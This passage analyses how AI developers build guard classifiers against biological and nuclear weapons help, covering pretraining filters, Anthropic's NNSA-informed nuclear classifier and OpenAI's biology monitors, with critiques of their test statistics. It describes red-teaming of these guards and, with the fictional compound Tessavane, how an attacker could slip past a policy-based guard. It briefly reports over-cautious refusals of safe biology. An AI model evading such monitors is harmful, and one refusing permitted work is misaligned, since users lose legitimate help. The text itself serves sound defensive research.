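O'Brien and colleagues started from documents that others had already sorted. WMDP's restricted collection of 24,453 biology documents consists of papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. According to Li and colleagues, it includes the papers the WMDP biology questions were based on. The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, use a form to ask applicants to name all their collaborators and not to share the collection without permission. Since the papers are already published, the form protects the selection, which is in effect an expert's reading list on the subject.

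Li and colleagues estimate that WMDP cost over $200,000 to develop, and O'Brien and colleagues expect a collection of truly dangerous material to be even harder to assemble. WMDP covers knowledge close to the hazard, so O'Brien and colleagues' filter learned to recognize what they call biothreat proxy knowledge. Below, "hazard-related" refers to this milder material.

For contrast, Li and colleagues also collected 66,360 general biology papers. To keep hazardous work out, they excluded papers that matched keywords for the dangerous topics. This filter makes the labels cleaner but probably also removes many of the best near-miss examples, such as a public-health paper on a dangerous virus.

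Li and colleagues' work shows the risk of using harmless texts that are too far from the boundary. They tried to erase hazardous biology from finished models, using the restricted papers as the material to forget and Wikipedia text as the material to keep. One model's score on college biology barely moved, from 65.3% to 64.6%, but its score on introductory virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is below chance. Erasing knowledge is a different task from classifying text, but a classifier trained on the same contrast could easily flag all of virology as dangerous.

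O'Brien and colleagues saw a related problem. Nearly all their labelled texts were scientific papers, whereas the same knowledge can turn up online in lectures, news articles or exam questions. They therefore added two further kinds of text:

| Type of text | Hazard-related | Not hazard-related | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-curated papers | 15,231 | 59,041 | Labels of relatively high quality |
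| Papers that a language model rewrote | 45,801 | 18,575 | Similar content in other forms |
| Web pages that a language model labelled | 6,485 | 53,051 | Closer match to the text the filter will read |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | |

The curated texts that are not hazard-related also include material on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law.

O'Brien and colleagues used one of Meta's openly released Llama models to rewrite each hazard-related paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They kept all versions of a paper together in either the training set or the test set, so that the filter was never tested on a rewritten copy of a paper it had trained on. Rewriting takes less knowledge than writing from scratch because the paper supplies the facts. A generator trained on filtered data might manage some of it, since their own filtered models could answer questions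 about a passage in the prompt. But the instructions for lectures and articles also asked for explanations of complex concepts, and a model that never learned the subject would probably get those wrong.

For the web pages, they used Llama 3.3 70B to judge about 75,000 pages from their pretraining data, telling it to count borderline cases as hazard-related. This step does need a model that knows the subject. Rathi and Radford, who used Claude Sonnet 4 to label documents for their medical filter, point out that their labelling models were far more capable than the models they trained. A frontier developer will find it harder to get a labeller that is so much more capable than the model it is training.

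According to O'Brien and colleagues, generating and labelling the training examples with Llama took about two-thirds of the computing used for the filter, more than twice as much as running the finished classifier over the pretraining data.

The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Llama extracted candidate terms from the 15,231 hazard-related training papers and checked whether each was relevant to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if the hazard-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the curated biology papers. A document with two or more blocklist terms goes to the second stage, a small text classifier called ModernBERT, which they fine-tuned on the 198,184 texts in the table. In the stricter version, the blocklist removes such documents outright.

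### Why precision fell from 58% to 44%

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on texts they had held back. On papers and rewritten papers, its precision was 58% and its recall 98%. When they added web pages to the test, precision fell to 44% while recall stayed at 98%. Part of that fall is arithmetic and doesn't show that the blocklist works less well on web pages.

As in the Tessavane example, precision depends on the share of hazard-related texts in the test (π) as well as on recall (r) and the false-positive rate (f):

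precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))

By a rough calculation from the published counts, the change in the mix of texts accounts for nearly 8 of the 14 points of lost precision. In the test without web pages, 43% of the texts were hazard-related, and the blocklist wrongly flagged about 53% of the others. Adding web pages lowered the hazard-related share to 36%, which would have reduced precision to about 50.5% if recall and the false-positive rate had stayed the same. The other 6 points or so come from the false-positive rate, which rose to about 69%.

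Even this rise is partly an effect of how O'Brien and colleagues chose the web pages. They drew them from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist was bound to flag all of them, including the harmless ones. Llama judged 1,027 of the 7,664 web pages in the test to be hazard-related, so precision on web pages was about 13%. In the whole sample of about 75,000 pages, it was 11%. The 44% figure averages a fairly good result on papers and a poor one on web pages, and it would have been different if the researchers had added more or fewer web pages.

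The same choice of pages also inflates the recall. The test excluded hazard-related pages that avoid the listed terms, so the blocklist could not miss them. O'Brien and colleagues take the high recall to suggest that their filter catches the vast majority of hazard-related documents. That is reasonable for papers, which supplied the terms, but the test provides no evidence about web pages that describe the same things in plainer words.

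Their better evidence comes from the models they trained on the filtered data. They used a version of the WMDP biology test in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. The unfiltered model scored 36.3%. The model trained on data filtered by the blocklist alone scored 24.4%, and the one trained on data filtered by both stages scored 25.7%. Random guessing would score 25%. If the filter had missed many hazard-related documents, the filtered models should have scored higher. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they never measured the filter's accuracy on the real pretraining data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

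These scores also contrast with the results of Anthropic's two-step filter. In the final phase of training, Deep Ignorance's blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding classifier review reduced this to 4.96%. Although the classifier restored nearly half the removed documents, the models' hazardous knowledge hardly rose. In Anthropic's experiment, adding the second step cancelled the filter's whole effect. This difference fits Chen and colleagues' explanation, because Deep Ignorance's classifier had learned from labelled examples, including web pages, whereas Sonnet had only an instruction.

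The comparison is inconclusive because the two experiments use different models and cover different ranges of hazards. O'Brien and colleagues also set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it restored a document only if every part scored close to zero.

### The removed documents as training examples

The blocklist removed 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents, or roughly 35 million. If 11% of those are hazard-related, as in the sample that Llama judged, that is nearly 4 million documents, compared with 24,453 papers in the restricted collection. This estimate is very rough, but a supply that large might appeal to someone building a guard. The removed documents also take no extra work to collect, and they include forms of writing that no one would have thought to ask a model for.

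Most of the removed documents are harmless, however, and the mistakes follow a pattern. Even with the classifier's review, the filter removed a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. The blocklist includes terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics". A guard trained to treat every removed document as hazardous would probably learn to flag harmless text about Covid, among other things.

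A filter can tolerate this because its false positives do little harm. O'Brien and colleagues removed a tenth of their models' training documents with little effect on general knowledge, and they conclude in their summary that removing too little is a more common concern than removing too much. A guard's false positives affect users, who are refused when they ask about oil prices. A developer that reuses the documents must therefore relabel them more strictly than for the filter.

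The Llama labels in Deep Ignorance are a small version of this, splitting flagged pages into a minority that are hazard-related and a large majority that are harmless but share their vocabulary. The harmless pages are near-miss examples, which the curated papers lack, so the flagged pages can supply examples for both sides of the classifier's boundary.

Errors in the new labels would matter. Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels from their medical filter and found that, when the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, which removed far more text, and training a larger model on the rest. This works for a filter, but a guard with a very low threshold would block too many harmless conversations.

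Glarou and Jaggi come closest to reusing filtered documents in this way. Using medical text as a stand-in, they have a classifier select both the documents to remove and the documents for the model to train against. They set a different threshold for each purpose because a developer may want to remove more than the best examples of a subject. A guard builder could likewise remove anything suspicious but train the guard only on documents with high scores. *Safety Pretraining* instead uses a classifier to sort web data into safe and unsafe text, then recasts the unsafe text in safer narratives.

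A worse problem is that a guard trained only on the documents a filter removed misses the same kinds of dangerous text as the filter. If the filter misses dangerous text written in everyday language, that text stays in the pretraining data, where the generator learns from it, and the guard gets no examples of it. The generator would then have dangerous knowledge in the same area where the guard is weak, although the developer added the guard partly to make up for the filter's mistakes. A test set drawn from the removed documents would not expose the problem. Glarou and Jaggi give a similar warning about their own experiment, where one classifier both selected the training data and defined some of the test data. At least some of the guard's examples therefore have to come from another source.

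### What papers leave out

Papers and synthetic answers have almost opposite strengths. A published paper comes from people who did the work, so its technical content is usually sound and its vocabulary specialized. An expert-written answer about Tessavane that reads like a laboratory notebook would be closer to the training examples of a guard trained on papers than to those of a guard trained on a filtered model's guesses. Synthetic answers resemble the text that an output guard has to classify, but they are limited to what the model had learned and the topics somebody asked about.

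The most obvious gap for a chat guard is that papers contain no requests. An input guard trained only on papers would have to recognize a dangerous question by its resemblance to statements about the same subject. A long technical question might resemble a paper closely enough, but "why did it turn brown?" would not. Papers also contain no conversations, so a whole-exchange guard would have no examples of a vague follow-up that must be read together with the previous answer.

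Researchers who erase knowledge from models have already run into this limitation. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) proposes a new erasure method and tests it on WMDP. It leaves four other methods out of those experiments because they need dialogue data, while WMDP supplies plain documents.

Papers also differ from advice in what they include. Authors report what they did and found, usually for readers who already know the standard techniques. Someone who asks a chatbot for help may want the steps in order, with substitutes for missing equipment and an explanation of what went wrong last time. Li and colleagues note that some WMDP biology questions test practical knowledge of this sort, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment. A guard that has learned the subject only from papers may judge text by its formal style, so that it passes dangerous instructions written in a chatty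 tone and flags a student's summary of a journal article.

Another difficulty is that the labels identify a paper's subject, and a subject covers more than the texts that would help someone cause harm. Li and colleagues used a stricter rule for their cybersecurity collection. A language model rated passages from GitHub, a code-sharing site, from 0 to 10, and they kept only those that scored 9 or more. To score high, a passage had to do more than discuss the subject; it had to contain enough detail for a reader to act on. This rule is closer to the distinction a guard has to make, and a developer could apply it to biology papers if it had a labeller that could tell a usable method from a vague one.

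Rewriting can supply some of the missing forms. O'Brien and colleagues asked for lectures, exams and articles, and a developer could also ask for conversations. To test their models, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from paper abstracts. They asked for questions that an expert could answer without the abstract and a layperson could answer only with it. These questions are closer to conversation than the abstracts are, but few people talk to a chatbot in exam questions.

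The training examples should also cover other languages. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English, and they suspect that this is why it removed some harmless translation exercises, including one about drought monitoring. Such a classifier could also miss a dangerous answer in another language.

Labels on whole papers raise the same difficulty for an output guard as Anthropic's labels on whole answers did, but it may be less serious than it looks. Rathi and Radford trained classifiers to judge individual tokens, giving each token the label of the document or sentence it came from. These classifiers were only slightly worse than classifiers trained on a separate label for each token. Document labels may therefore be good enough to train a guard that checks text while the generator is still writing it, at least for a subject as distinctive as medicine.

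Rathi and Radford also offer a small hint about the balance between papers and other text. About three-quarters of their classifier's training documents were academic papers, and the rest were web pages. When they pretrained the underlying model on extra medical papers, the classifier's F1 rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on the mixed test but fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on web pages alone. These differences are tiny and could be chance. Making the classifier larger helped on both tests, so for text unlike papers, adding more papers may help less than using a better model or adding examples of that text.

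Rewriting a paper cannot recover details the paper leaves out. A model could turn a methods section into a friendly conversation, but it would have to invent the user's failed first attempt and the advice that corrects it. An unfiltered model might invent these well. A filtered one would again be guessing, so a developer without an unfiltered model would need an expert to write or correct the examples.

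## The nuclear classifier: a government agency supplies indicators instead of secrets

Most of the experts who could write or correct a guard's examples about nuclear weapons work for governments, and secrecy law stops them from telling a company much of what they know. Using an unfiltered model to write the examples is also legally risky, because in the United States even a design based on public sources can be secret. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* reports that the government classified a bomb design that a Princeton undergraduate worked out in 1976 from public information.

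The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, nevertheless helped Anthropic build a guard classifier without revealing secrets. It gave the company a list of indicators, or signs that a conversation may be about developing a nuclear weapon. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025.

### How the list became a guard

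The work began as a test of the generator. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that the NNSA had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 and would continue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until February 2025. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which presumably let the NNSA's staff use classified knowledge in their questions without exposing it.

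After a year of this, the NNSA wrote the indicators at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read them. According to Anthropic, they are meant to separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't quote any of the indicators, but the fictional compound Tessavane shows how one might work. Suppose the recipe is secret and depends on keeping the mixture unusually cold. A chemist who knows this can't tell the guard's developer, but she can advise the developer to be suspicious of anyone who asks about both this family of compounds and how to cool a large vessel without a supplier finding out. The developer can then write requests that fit the description, along with near-miss requests from ice cream makers, without learning what the cold is for.

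Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the real list into a classifier, but the company doesn't explain how. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train and test the classifier, but Anthropic mentions only the testing. If it did train on them, the indicators played the same role as the harmful part of a constitution. Anthropic could also have given the list to a language model as an instruction, which would require no training examples.

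To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on the NNSA's comments and repeated the process.

The NNSA therefore kept classified facts to itself and gave Anthropic indicators, example prompts and comments on the results. Anthropic gave the NNSA access to its models, synthetic prompts and the classifier's scores, but not users' conversations. To protect privacy, the company generated prompts instead of using real conversations, an Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop in *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*.

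A developer with a filtered generator could probably copy much of this method, since the agency's examples would show the generator how an expert phrases a question, and the agency would do the judging. But the method would help much less with an output guard, which also needs examples of dangerous answers. Anthropic calls the test items "exchanges" in one place, so some may have included answers, but it doesn't say who wrote those answers or whether anyone checked that they were correct.

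### What the test figures show

Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries in the test, produced no false positives and labelled 96.2% of all the items correctly. The first figure is the recall, so the classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts. (Axios originally described the 5.2% as harmless conversations marked harmful, and later corrected its story.)

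Together, the three figures reveal the mix of prompts in the test. Since there were no false positives, every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. If π is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

1 − accuracy = (1 − recall) · π

π = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

So about 73% of the prompts were concerning and 27% were benign. Because the published figures are rounded, the concerning share could be anywhere between 71% and 75%.

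Anthropic gives no counts, but FedScoop reports more than 300 synthetic prompts. If the published test used all of them, it had at least 312, the smallest total above 300 that fits the percentages with a whole number of misses. A total of 316 would also fit, with 231 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 12, and 85 benign ones.

Zero false positives among 85 prompts is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on f with 95% confidence:

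(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

The guard flagged none of the 85 benign prompts. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3.5%, so it could still wrongly flag one harmless nuclear conversation in 30.

That would matter a great deal in use, where concerning conversations are much rarer than in the test. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were concerning (an invented figure), a million such conversations would include 100 concerning ones, and the guard would catch about 95 of them. With a false-positive rate of 3.5%, it would also flag about 35,000 harmless ones. For half of its flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.01%. To establish that with the rule of three, Anthropic would need to test about 32,000 benign prompts without a single false positive.

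Even the 3.5% limit is optimistic, because it holds only if the prompts are independent and resemble real traffic. Anthropic generated them from a smaller set of examples, so many of them may be alike. If the 85 benign prompts were variations on 15 originals, and the guard treated all versions of an original the same way, the test would amount to only 15 trials and the limit would be close to 20%. Anthropic also refined the classifier over several rounds, and it doesn't say whether the published figures come from prompts used in that refinement. If they do, the figures may overstate the classifier's performance.

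The recall is less uncertain. With 12 misses among 231 prompts, its 95% range is about 91% to 97%, although this again applies only to prompts like those in the test. Results may not carry over to other kinds of text. For instance, the classifier that did best on synthetic answers in Chen and colleagues' work made their filter worse on real documents.

### False alarms and a surprise test

Anthropic had already deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic when it announced it, as an experimental part of its system for detecting misuse. Anthropic says the classifier monitors conversations, but doesn't say that a flag blocks the answer. If a flag only leads to a review, a false alarm inconveniences the user much less than a refusal would.

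The classifier soon produced false alarms, flagging some conversations that were only about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic corrected these with what it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews many flagged conversations together. A question about a country's weapons program may be hard to interpret alone, but it is easier to explain when seen with a hundred similar questions from the week of a news story.

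This approach is best suited to mistakes that many users trigger at once. It would probably do less for a historian whose unusual research topic makes their conversations unlike anyone else's. A summary of a large batch of mostly harmless conversations might also hide a dangerous one.

The false alarms also suggest that the benign test prompts were too easy. Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic data contained clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, while real conversations often fell into gray areas. It still says the classifier performed well on live traffic, but gives no false-positive rate or recall for this period.

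Anthropic's main evidence that the classifier catches real danger comes from an accidental test. Some of its own red teamers, who didn't know about the classifier, were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged the prompts. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red teamers weren't writing for this classifier and, as far as Anthropic's account shows, had no list of indicators to follow. But Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts there were. Someone who really wanted a weapon would have a reason to sound innocent, which these red teamers apparently did not.

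### Misses that neither side would notice

Anthropic could find the news-related false alarms because its staff or its summarizing tool reviewed the flagged conversations, and recognizing a discussion of the news takes no secret knowledge. A miss is much harder to find. Nobody has a particular reason to read a conversation that the classifier passed, and an Anthropic employee who did read it might not know the classified fact that makes a dull technical question alarming. The NNSA's experts would know, but the separation that allowed the two organizations to cooperate also keeps those experts from seeing users' conversations.

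Secrecy probably affects the list of indicators as well. The chemist's hint about cooling reveals that temperature matters in making Tessavane. If she thought this revealed too much, she could omit the hint or weaken it to "asks about industrial cooling", which would also flag harmless questions from ice cream factories. The signs that best identify an expert are likely to reveal the most, so a list that an agency can share may be better at catching beginners than experts.

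The list may also become outdated. The NNSA based it on red teaming that began with Claude 3 Sonnet, and later models can help with more advanced work, so users may ask different questions. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, chemical weapons experts rated its help at or near a specialist's level, mostly in a few areas. They also found that it stated calculated quantities with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source or made them up, and that they could tell which only by redoing the calculations. If nuclear answers have the same flaw, a company may need the government's help to tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. The summary of catastrophic risks in Anthropic's report on those tests has headings for autonomy and for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear weapons, so it gives outsiders little idea of how much the nuclear risk has changed.

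Other nuclear threats may fall outside a list about weapons development. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) concerns the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian facilities. The Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded with other large AI companies, consulted nuclear security experts in a series of workshops in 2025. It argues that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. It also worries that a model could combine scattered public information about a facility and reveal a weakness. Each piece might be harmless by itself, so neither a classifier for weapons questions nor a filter that checks one document at a time would detect much.

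The Forum says that, for the same reason, knowledge that is harmful in isolation is harder to identify here than in biology or chemistry. As possible safeguards, it mentions removing information from models and using classifiers to flag keywords, and it suggests limiting how much sensitive information is public. It calls the effectiveness of data filtering an open research question.

The NNSA could look for some of the misses without disclosing any secrets. It could run a copy of the classifier in a secure environment, test it on prompts that contain classified details, and tell Anthropic only how many the classifier missed. Anthropic could then learn that the classifier was missing some prompts, but it might not learn enough to fix the problem. Anthropic's account doesn't mention a test of this kind.

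Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reported in July that Anthropic was hiring analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. These specialists might spot more of the classifier's misses than general reviewers would, but any who had learned secrets in a government job still couldn't write them into the company's training data.

### Uptake and the dispute with the government

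Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, hoping that other developers would build similar guards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The Forum's January 2026 update links to Anthropic's account of the classifier but doesn't report that any other member has adopted it.

The update does confirm that secrecy is an obstacle for other developers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they have difficulty designing tests for dangerous capabilities or deciding how much risk is too much without realistic information about threats. This is partly why the Forum chose to study the security of facilities and materials, which it could do without highly classified information about weapons. It may also develop tests that use no sensitive or classified information. Uptake could be hard to see from outside, since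 the Forum says on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page that it will publish material on the subject only after domain experts have reviewed it.

Anthropic suggested that the partnership could be a model for other areas of national security. But it has less need of a government-written list for biology and chemistry, because much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers and a company can hire specialists who are free to discuss it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with panels of internal and external specialists, including a biology panel from the consulting firm Deloitte.

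The arrangement with the NNSA also depends on good relations with the government. In a post about the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, Anthropic listed the classifier among its past projects with the department and said it hoped to expand their work together. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over the company's refusal to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*) that the Energy Department was reviewing all existing contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology.

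Anthropic already has the indicators and the classifier, so it could presumably keep running the classifier without the NNSA. Updating it would be harder, because Anthropic would lose its source of new indicators and the experts who check its labels.

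## OpenAI's biology monitors and gpt-oss-safeguard: expert labels and written policies

OpenAI could work directly with experts on its biology guard because no secrecy rules prevented it. The experts helped shape the policy that the guard applies and labelled conversations for testing the guard. The guard has two stages. A fast classifier first picks out text about biology. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, then checks that text against the policy.

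OpenAI deployed this guard in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and use tools. In the agent's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI says it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards for that level of risk as a precaution. The agent had considerable biological knowledge, though. Seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version, and on tasks that needed only knowledge it performed about as well as an expert.

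### What each stage has to know

OpenAI worked with outside specialists, including some from SecureBio, to map how someone might turn a known virus into a weapon and where AI would help most. It then wrote a policy with three main categories. "Biological weaponization" covers help that has almost no legitimate use, such as evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. "High-risk dual use" covers any help that would meaningfully advance work on a self-replicating biological agent, even if the user is developing a vaccine. "Low-risk dual use" covers general explanations that would not enable the laboratory work.

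The last two categories may cover the same subject, but they differ in how much an answer would help. An essay on why yeast makes bread rise and a tested recipe are both about baking, but only the recipe lets a beginner produce a loaf. To apply this policy, the second stage has to judge whether a text contains enough correct detail to act on.

The first stage has a much easier task, because it only decides whether a text is about biology. A developer can train it on ordinary textbooks and conversations, without hazardous examples. A filtered model could probably do this task too, since Rathi and Radford's probes on models trained without medical text could still identify it. The two-stage design therefore requires hazardous knowledge only in the reasoning monitor.

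The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. With a filtered generator, these checks could give the guard access to a hazardous document that the generator was using.

### What the recall figures measure

OpenAI tested the two stages separately, on very different texts:

| Stage | Task | Test texts | Source of labels | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
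| Topic classifier | Separate biology from everything else | Requests and answers that represent ordinary traffic | Synthetic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate weaponization and high-risk dual use from other biology | Attacks that an earlier monitor missed, and borderline cases | Biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

"Synthetic" presumably means that a language model assigned the labels, which is reasonable for a question as simple as whether a text is about biology. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold for a recall of at least 95%. At the published rates, for every 100 biology texts, the classifier passes on about 130 texts, 96 about biology and 34 false alarms. The false alarms use some computing but needn't affect users, because the monitor can still clear them. The four missed biology texts are more serious because they never reach the monitor. If dangerous texts are no easier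 to recognize as biology than harmless ones, 4% of them skip the second stage.

Multiplying the two recalls suggests that the system catches about 80% of dangerous texts, but the share in real traffic could be higher or lower. The monitor's test was deliberately hard, and many dangerous texts in real traffic may be easier to recognize than attacks that have already beaten one monitor. However, the test could include only misses that somebody had noticed. If OpenAI also used those misses to improve the monitor, the test would overstate its performance on new attacks. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did this, because the system card describes the monitor's test cases but not its training examples.

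The monitor's precision is also hard to interpret without the mix of texts in the test. If P is precision, r is recall and π is the share of hazardous texts, the false-positive rate is

f = r · (1 − P)/P · π/(1 − π)

If half the test texts were hazardous, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones; if a quarter were, it wrongly flagged about 15%. Either rate would be far too high for ordinary biology questions, but the test texts were borderline cases, and OpenAI says it chose high recall even though this meant blocking some safe uses.

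OpenAI says the experts "cross calibrated" their labels, which presumably means they compared judgments to apply the policy consistently. It also acknowledges that the policy may conflict with expert opinion, because experts don't fully agree about dual-use work.

In a red-teaming exercise, sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get forbidden content out of the agent. They made 179 submissions, each with a completed checklist of dangerous content, and sixteen of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds on the checklist. OpenAI fixed the problem in some cases, but in others it reviewed the content and decided that the policy allowed it. The monitor's recall of 83.8% therefore measures agreement with one group of experts applying one policy. The red teamers also reported 25 cases in which the agent was too cautious about safe biology, which could serve as near-miss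 examples.

### The monitors in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a guard that still has two stages. The first now combines several topic classifiers, some of which read the generator's activations, as the probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* do. A flag from any of them sends the text to the second stage. Adding a classifier this way can only raise recall, though it also adds false alarms. The second stage is a reasoning model that OpenAI trained for the task and describes as similar to its openly released guard, gpt-oss-safeguard.

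For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds another set of activation classifiers, which detect signs that the generator is about to write something harmful. If they do, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model because activations differ between models, which makes them harder to reuse than a text-only guard. A developer that relies on activation classifiers therefore has to keep its hazardous examples and use them again for every new generator.

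OpenAI tested Astra's guard on three kinds of examples: borderline or possibly high-risk cases based on real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior that had not appeared in traffic. Experts in biology and cybersecurity and some OpenAI employees checked the examples. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor performed about as well on them as GPT-5.5's did.

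SecureBio tested the safeguards with its own benchmark, BioTIER. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) describes the benchmark as 542 prompts written by experts with doctoral-level knowledge. The experts sorted the prompts into topics that nobody should get help with, topics for verified researchers, and harmless biology, some of it close to the boundary. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99% to 95.3%.

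These figures cover the generator and the guard together, so they don't give the guard's recall. Some of the 17.1% of requests that Astra failed to refuse may also reflect disagreement about the policy, because SecureBio itself drew the boundary for BioTIER. SecureBio has noted that non-refusals vary in how risky they are.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI again rated the model's biological and chemical capability as High, the level that calls for these safeguards. An accident during testing gave some evidence of what the guard contributes. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused a set of requests for help with evading DNA screening, whereas every variant with the full production safeguards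 refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them even without the classifiers.

The guard was apparently compensating for a generator that had largely stopped refusing. But OpenAI's 2025 policy lists evasion of DNA screening as an example of weaponization, so these requests were probably among the easiest for a guard with a written policy to recognize.

### A guard built on a filtered model

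gpt-oss-safeguard is of particular interest here because its makers filtered the pretraining data of the model underneath it. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. It says that it filtered their pretraining data by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. In October it released gpt-oss-safeguard in the same two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. In the technical report, OpenAI confirms that these are fine-tuned versions of the corresponding gpt-oss models. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, so any gaps that the filter left in gpt-oss remain in the guard unless the new training data happened to fill them.

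So a developer has already built a guard from a filtered base model, a case that Sharma and colleagues' comparison of base models didn't cover. The size of the gaps is harder to know because filters vary so much in strength.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy and a text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. Most guards instead learn one set of rules during training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. A moderator can read the model's reasoning to see why it flagged something.

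TechInformed reported that gpt-oss-safeguard builds on Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses internally. Training a model to apply policies presumably still requires texts labeled with correct verdicts, but the texts don't have to be about weapons. Training on policies about spam or insults could teach general skills such as checking each condition and noticing exemptions. For a developer without hazardous examples, this is the main attraction of the approach.

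The published results give the idea some support. TechInformed reports that gpt-oss-safeguard was more accurate than both gpt-oss and gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies. The improvement over gpt-oss must come from the fine-tuning, because the two share the same pretraining. Its advantage over gpt-5-thinking is more surprising, because that was a stronger model that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology. Evidently the test depended more on skill at applying policies than on specialist knowledge. The results are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on CBRN content, where specialist knowledge matters most, and an average across many policies can hide a weakness on one of them.

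The safety results in the technical report don't settle the question either, because OpenAI measured how gpt-oss-safeguard behaves as a chatbot, in case people use it that way, and not how well it classifies text under a policy. The closest evidence is OpenAI's test of Astra's reasoning monitor on biology cases that experts had checked. But that monitor may resemble gpt-oss-safeguard only in method, and it may be built on a model with much more knowledge of biology.

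According to TechInformed, OpenAI itself says that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still do better than a reasoning guard on some complex risks. A reasoning guard may also be too slow and expensive to run on everything, which is a good reason to put a fast topic classifier in front of it.

### Can a written policy replace hazardous examples?

A written policy can replace some training examples. To teach a classifier that vaccine research is allowed but advice on evading DNA screening is not, a developer would need many examples of each, whereas a policy can state the rule in two sentences. A policy can also cover a category for which no examples exist yet. It doesn't have to spell out every case if the guard's training already covered the subject. For example, a policy that forbids help with nerve agents doesn't need to list the compounds if the guard can already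 recognize them.

A guard that doesn't know the subject can rely only on the policy's wording. Suppose the policy forbids help with making Tessavane, the fictional compound, and an answer describes the process in the style of a laboratory notebook, with a catalogue number in place of the name. A chemist who knows the process would recognize the steps, but a guard built on a model that never read about Tessavane would treat them as a routine procedure that the policy doesn't mention. The guard might still infer the danger if the answer describes a poisonous product or the user has revealed the product's purpose, but a careful attacker would leave out such clues.

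The developer could add the catalogue number to the policy. The next attacker might describe the compound's structure instead, so the developer adds that too, followed by the usual starting materials and the temperatures that identify the process. Each addition helps the guard recognize Tessavane but also makes the policy more useful to someone who wants to make the compound. Eventually the policy is itself hazardous and someone has to keep it secure, as they would have had to do with the examples.

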